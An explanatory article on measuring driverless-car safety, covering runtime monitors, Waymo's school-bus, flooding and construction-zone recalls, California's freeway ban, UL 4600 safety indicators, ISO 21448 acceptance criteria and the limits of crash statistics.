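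A monitor's effect on safety also depends on how the car responds to an alarm. When SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images raises an alarm, the car does not brake, which is why the check added so many misses. A driverless car could slow down instead, but the check would then need a low false alarm rate to be useful. Engineers also have to remeasure a monitor's coverage whenever they retrain the network.

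Another difficulty is turning a safety goal into something a monitor can check. For a factory robot that must not hit people, the monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a car needs to react differently to pedestrians and moving vehicles. Laser distance alone does not distinguish the two, and a car that stopped for everything would be unusable. The monitor may therefore need its own learned classifier, which would also make errors.

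### Seeing correctly and deciding badly

Yu and colleagues assume that a vehicle's planner adds negligible risk, because planning software is mostly deterministic and engineers can verify it thoroughly in simulation. Two of Waymo's recalls are evidence against this assumption.

The first recall followed an event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The perception system had worked correctly. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars off faster roads where and when the risk of flooding was high.

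The other recall concerned school buses, which US drivers must not pass when the red lights are flashing and the stop arm is out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. The software has a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as an obstruction that should move. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

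A perfect detection rate for school buses would not have revealed this fault, and a simulation would have revealed it only if it included a bus that appeared to be waiting for the car to move. Waymo updated all its cars by 17 November 2025. But most of the violations NHTSA is now examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

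The same report describes a collision that falls between perception and decision. A Waymo car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, and then something briefly blocked the officer from view. Failing to detect the hidden officer is not an error in that frame, but the car still has to retain the instruction.

### Waymo's freeway suspension

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. In early November, three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets.

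Similar entries had happened before. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers those from the spring, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the autumn figures from the recall documents.

| Date in 2026 | Reported entries | Cause that Waymo gave |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April, Phoenix | 6 | The cars did not recognise ramp closure signs |
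| 18 May, San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Wrong priority for avoiding other hazards, failure to recognise the construction zone, or both |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | None reported |
| 9 November | 3 | None reported |

Perception was at fault in April, if perception includes understanding signs. Waymo's wording for May does not make clear whether the cars failed to recognise the zone or recognised it but gave it too little weight. The cars entered by driving between the cones that marked the closure, which suggests that they had detected the cones as obstacles, but Waymo does not say so in the filing.

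A car has to infer a lane closure from the positions of cones, signs and vehicles, because the closure is not itself an object that a detector can draw a box around. The car could therefore detect every cone and still not recognise the closure. Similarly, the car that tried to pass the highway patrol had probably detected the patrol vehicles, but it is unknown whether it recognised them as police or inferred what they were doing.

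Waymo updated its software in June so that its cars would recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and drive more slowly when they might be in one. Cars still entered construction zones in the autumn, but those incidents don't show whether the software failed to detect the zones or failed to respond to them correctly. Waymo has cited only unusual circumstances and is still working on a final remedy. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and respond to them before it lifts the ban.

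The entries came in clusters, with five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Clusters are expected when every car in a fleet runs much the same software, because a closure that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next. For the same reason, a thousand drives past the same closure provide far less evidence than a thousand drives past different closures.

### Indicators under UL 4600

The freeway entries caused no collisions or injuries, so they do not appear in crash statistics. UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous products, covers such events with safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement used to test a claim in the safety case, usually against a set limit. If the measurement exceeds the limit, the claim is wrong, even if no one has been harmed.

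Some SPIs describe the whole vehicle, such as near misses and broken traffic rules per mile. The eight freeway entries between 1 October and 6 November, about one every five days, would breach any plausible limit. Others test assumptions about components. If the safety case assumes that a backup system works 99% of the time but it works only 90% of the time, it fails ten times as often as assumed.

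An SPI can also track misses on the road through disagreements between sensors. If a vehicle detects objects by majority vote among three kinds of sensor, engineers can count how often two sensors report an object and the third does not. A rise in this count shows that one sensor is getting worse, even though the vehicle still detects those objects.

Surprises are a further group, such as objects with low confidence scores or whose class keeps changing, as happened before the Tempe crash. If surprises occur every few hours during testing, they will probably occur about as often after release. A falling rate of surprises is a sign of progress only if engineers examine odd events that did no harm. SPIs can reveal problems that a fixed test set cannot contain, but only after the vehicle has encountered them on the road.

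### Acceptance criteria in ISO 21448

A safety performance indicator (SPI) needs a limit, and that limit has to come from a decision about how much risk is acceptable. ISO 21448:2022 calls this decision the acceptance criterion. The criterion applies to the whole vehicle, so it covers the risk from misplaced bounding boxes, false alarms, untested conditions and bad driving decisions.

The standard leaves the number to the developer, and Yu and colleagues list three principles for choosing it. Developers can reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, require a new system to be at least as safe as a comparable existing one, or derive a limit from the natural death rate of an age group. For automated vehicles, developers usually compare the vehicle with skilled human drivers.

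This comparison can still produce very different limits. Besides their target of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, Yu and colleagues cite a limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour based on accidents on German motorways. The motorway figures that Oboril and colleagues used give about 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ severe accidents per hour, roughly 50 times that limit. The two calculations probably count different accidents, so anyone setting a criterion has to specify the kind of harm as well as the rate.

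According to Yu and colleagues, critics also object that the standard's method of splitting a criterion among causes treats some probabilities as independent of the system, even though the system can affect them. For example, a car's following distance affects how often it is in danger.

### What 270 million miles add

Crash records measure a vehicle's safety directly. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers have, and it also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes. These figures include the effects of missed objects, misplaced boxes, needless braking and bad decisions, in the proportions in which they occurred. A detection rate can't include all these effects because it measures only the detector's output.

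Even 270 million miles provide little evidence about fatal crashes, the rarest harm. Human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would average about 2.7 over this distance, but would still have about a 7% chance of having none. The miles also span many software versions and were driven only on the roads and in the weather in which the company chose to operate.

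An average crash rate, like an overall detection rate, can hide a danger that arises only in certain conditions. Suppose a fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on city streets but twice as many on freeways, where it drives 2% of its miles. If human drivers have the same injury crash rate per mile on both, the fleet still has 78% fewer injury crashes overall. Waymo's low crash rate is therefore compatible with the DMV's finding of an imminent hazard.

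Engineers can measure a detection rate before anyone is at risk. They can test a new software version overnight and get separate rates for children, cyclists or objects at 40 m, while a crash record for that version takes months or years to build up. The rate also counts misses that did no harm because a tracker covered the missed frames, another sensor found the object or the road was clear. If a new version starts to miss cyclists at dusk, a test with enough cyclists at dusk will show it before the first crash.
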